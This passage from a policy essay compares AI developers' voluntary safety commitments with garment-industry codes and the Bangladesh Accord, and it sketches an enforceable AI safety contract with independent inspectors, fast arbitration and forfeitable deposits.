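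Some of AI developers' promises are easier to check than others. Brundage and colleagues note that auditing of ordinary computer security is already mature, and anyone can see whether a company has published a risk rating. If AI follows the clothing industry, developers may improve on these items first, as factories did with fire exits, and make slower progress on harder problems such as loss of control.

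### A step towards law or a substitute for it

In April 1997, the San Francisco Examiner endorsed the Apparel Industry Partnership's code as a good first step, if companies were serious about making it work. Some critics said it would only lead to gentler sweatshops. People disagree about AI policies in similar terms.

In February 2025, Wildeford wrote in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments were a better place to start than people might think, but stronger measures would soon be necessary. Eitel thought the voluntary agreements of 2023 gave governments a roadmap for binding rules. Others put more trust in companies. *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* argued that states were poorly equipped to lead in the early stages, and an article in City Journal favoured self-regulation because laws change more slowly than the technology.

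Griffin (2023), who runs public policy at Mozilla, took the opposite view in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*. The article called the White House commitments a handshake agreement and compared them with promises that earlier internet companies had broken. MLex reported that David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told a hearing that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth".

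*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* points out that governments have often built public rules on private ones, which gives an industry reason to regulate itself early and so influence the law it expects. The European directive came 32 years after Nike's first code, while SB 53 took effect only 28 months after Anthropic's first policy. Voluntary policies have therefore not delayed AI legislation for long. But SB 53 shares the main weakness of those policies, because it leaves developers to write most of the rules it enforces.

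### What an Accord for AI would need

The Bangladesh Accord worked differently from a corporate code because someone other than the company could enforce it. A similar contract for AI would need the same four elements. The AI column is a sketch, and no developer appears to have signed such a contract.

| | Bangladesh Accord | Possible AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Unions | An employees' organisation, large customers or other developers |
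| Inspector | A chief inspector independent of brands, factories and unions | Evaluators whom a developer cannot send away, with pay from a common fund |
| Arbitrator | A tribunal whose decisions courts can enforce | The same, with technical experts and the power to act within days |
| Remedy | Repairs, money and lost orders | Delayed releases, restored safeguards and a forfeited deposit |

The counterparty is the hardest part to find. Garment unions had members inside the buildings, but no organisation represents everyone whom a dangerous model might harm. Other developers are a less obvious choice, but they might work. The Alliance's members all benefited from low prices, whereas an AI developer would gain if a rival had to delay a release, so it would have a motive to bring claims, including weak ones. An agreement among competitors to hold back products could also breach competition law.

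An inspector would need the right to publish findings, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which secrets to remove. Brundage and colleagues also propose borrowing a rule from financial auditing that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. They want a fair way to arbitrate disputes over such refusals.

Fast arbitration would matter more for AI developers than it did in Bangladesh, because a developer's policy can change before a case is resolved. The first arbitration case under the Accord took 17 months to settle, while Anthropic revised its safety policy four times in less than five months. A tribunal would also need precise terms to apply. The Accord's arbitrators never had to decide what "financially feasible" meant, but an AI tribunal could face a dispute over "acceptable risk" in its first case.

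Money alone would be a poor remedy for irreversible harm, but the risk of losing a large deposit could discourage a developer from breaking a promise. If the developer would gain $10 million by breaking it and had a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to exceed $20 million before keeping the promise became the cheaper choice.

Each developer would also worry about signing alone. An AI contract could be written to take effect only once enough companies had joined, like the draft that preceded the Accord. Requiring every leading developer to join would protect the first to sign but let any one of them block the contract. Too few brands signed the Accord's draft before Rana Plaza collapsed. To get an AI contract before a disaster, its supporters would need some other source of pressure, perhaps from large customers who make signing a condition of purchase, as universities did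 with their clothing licences.
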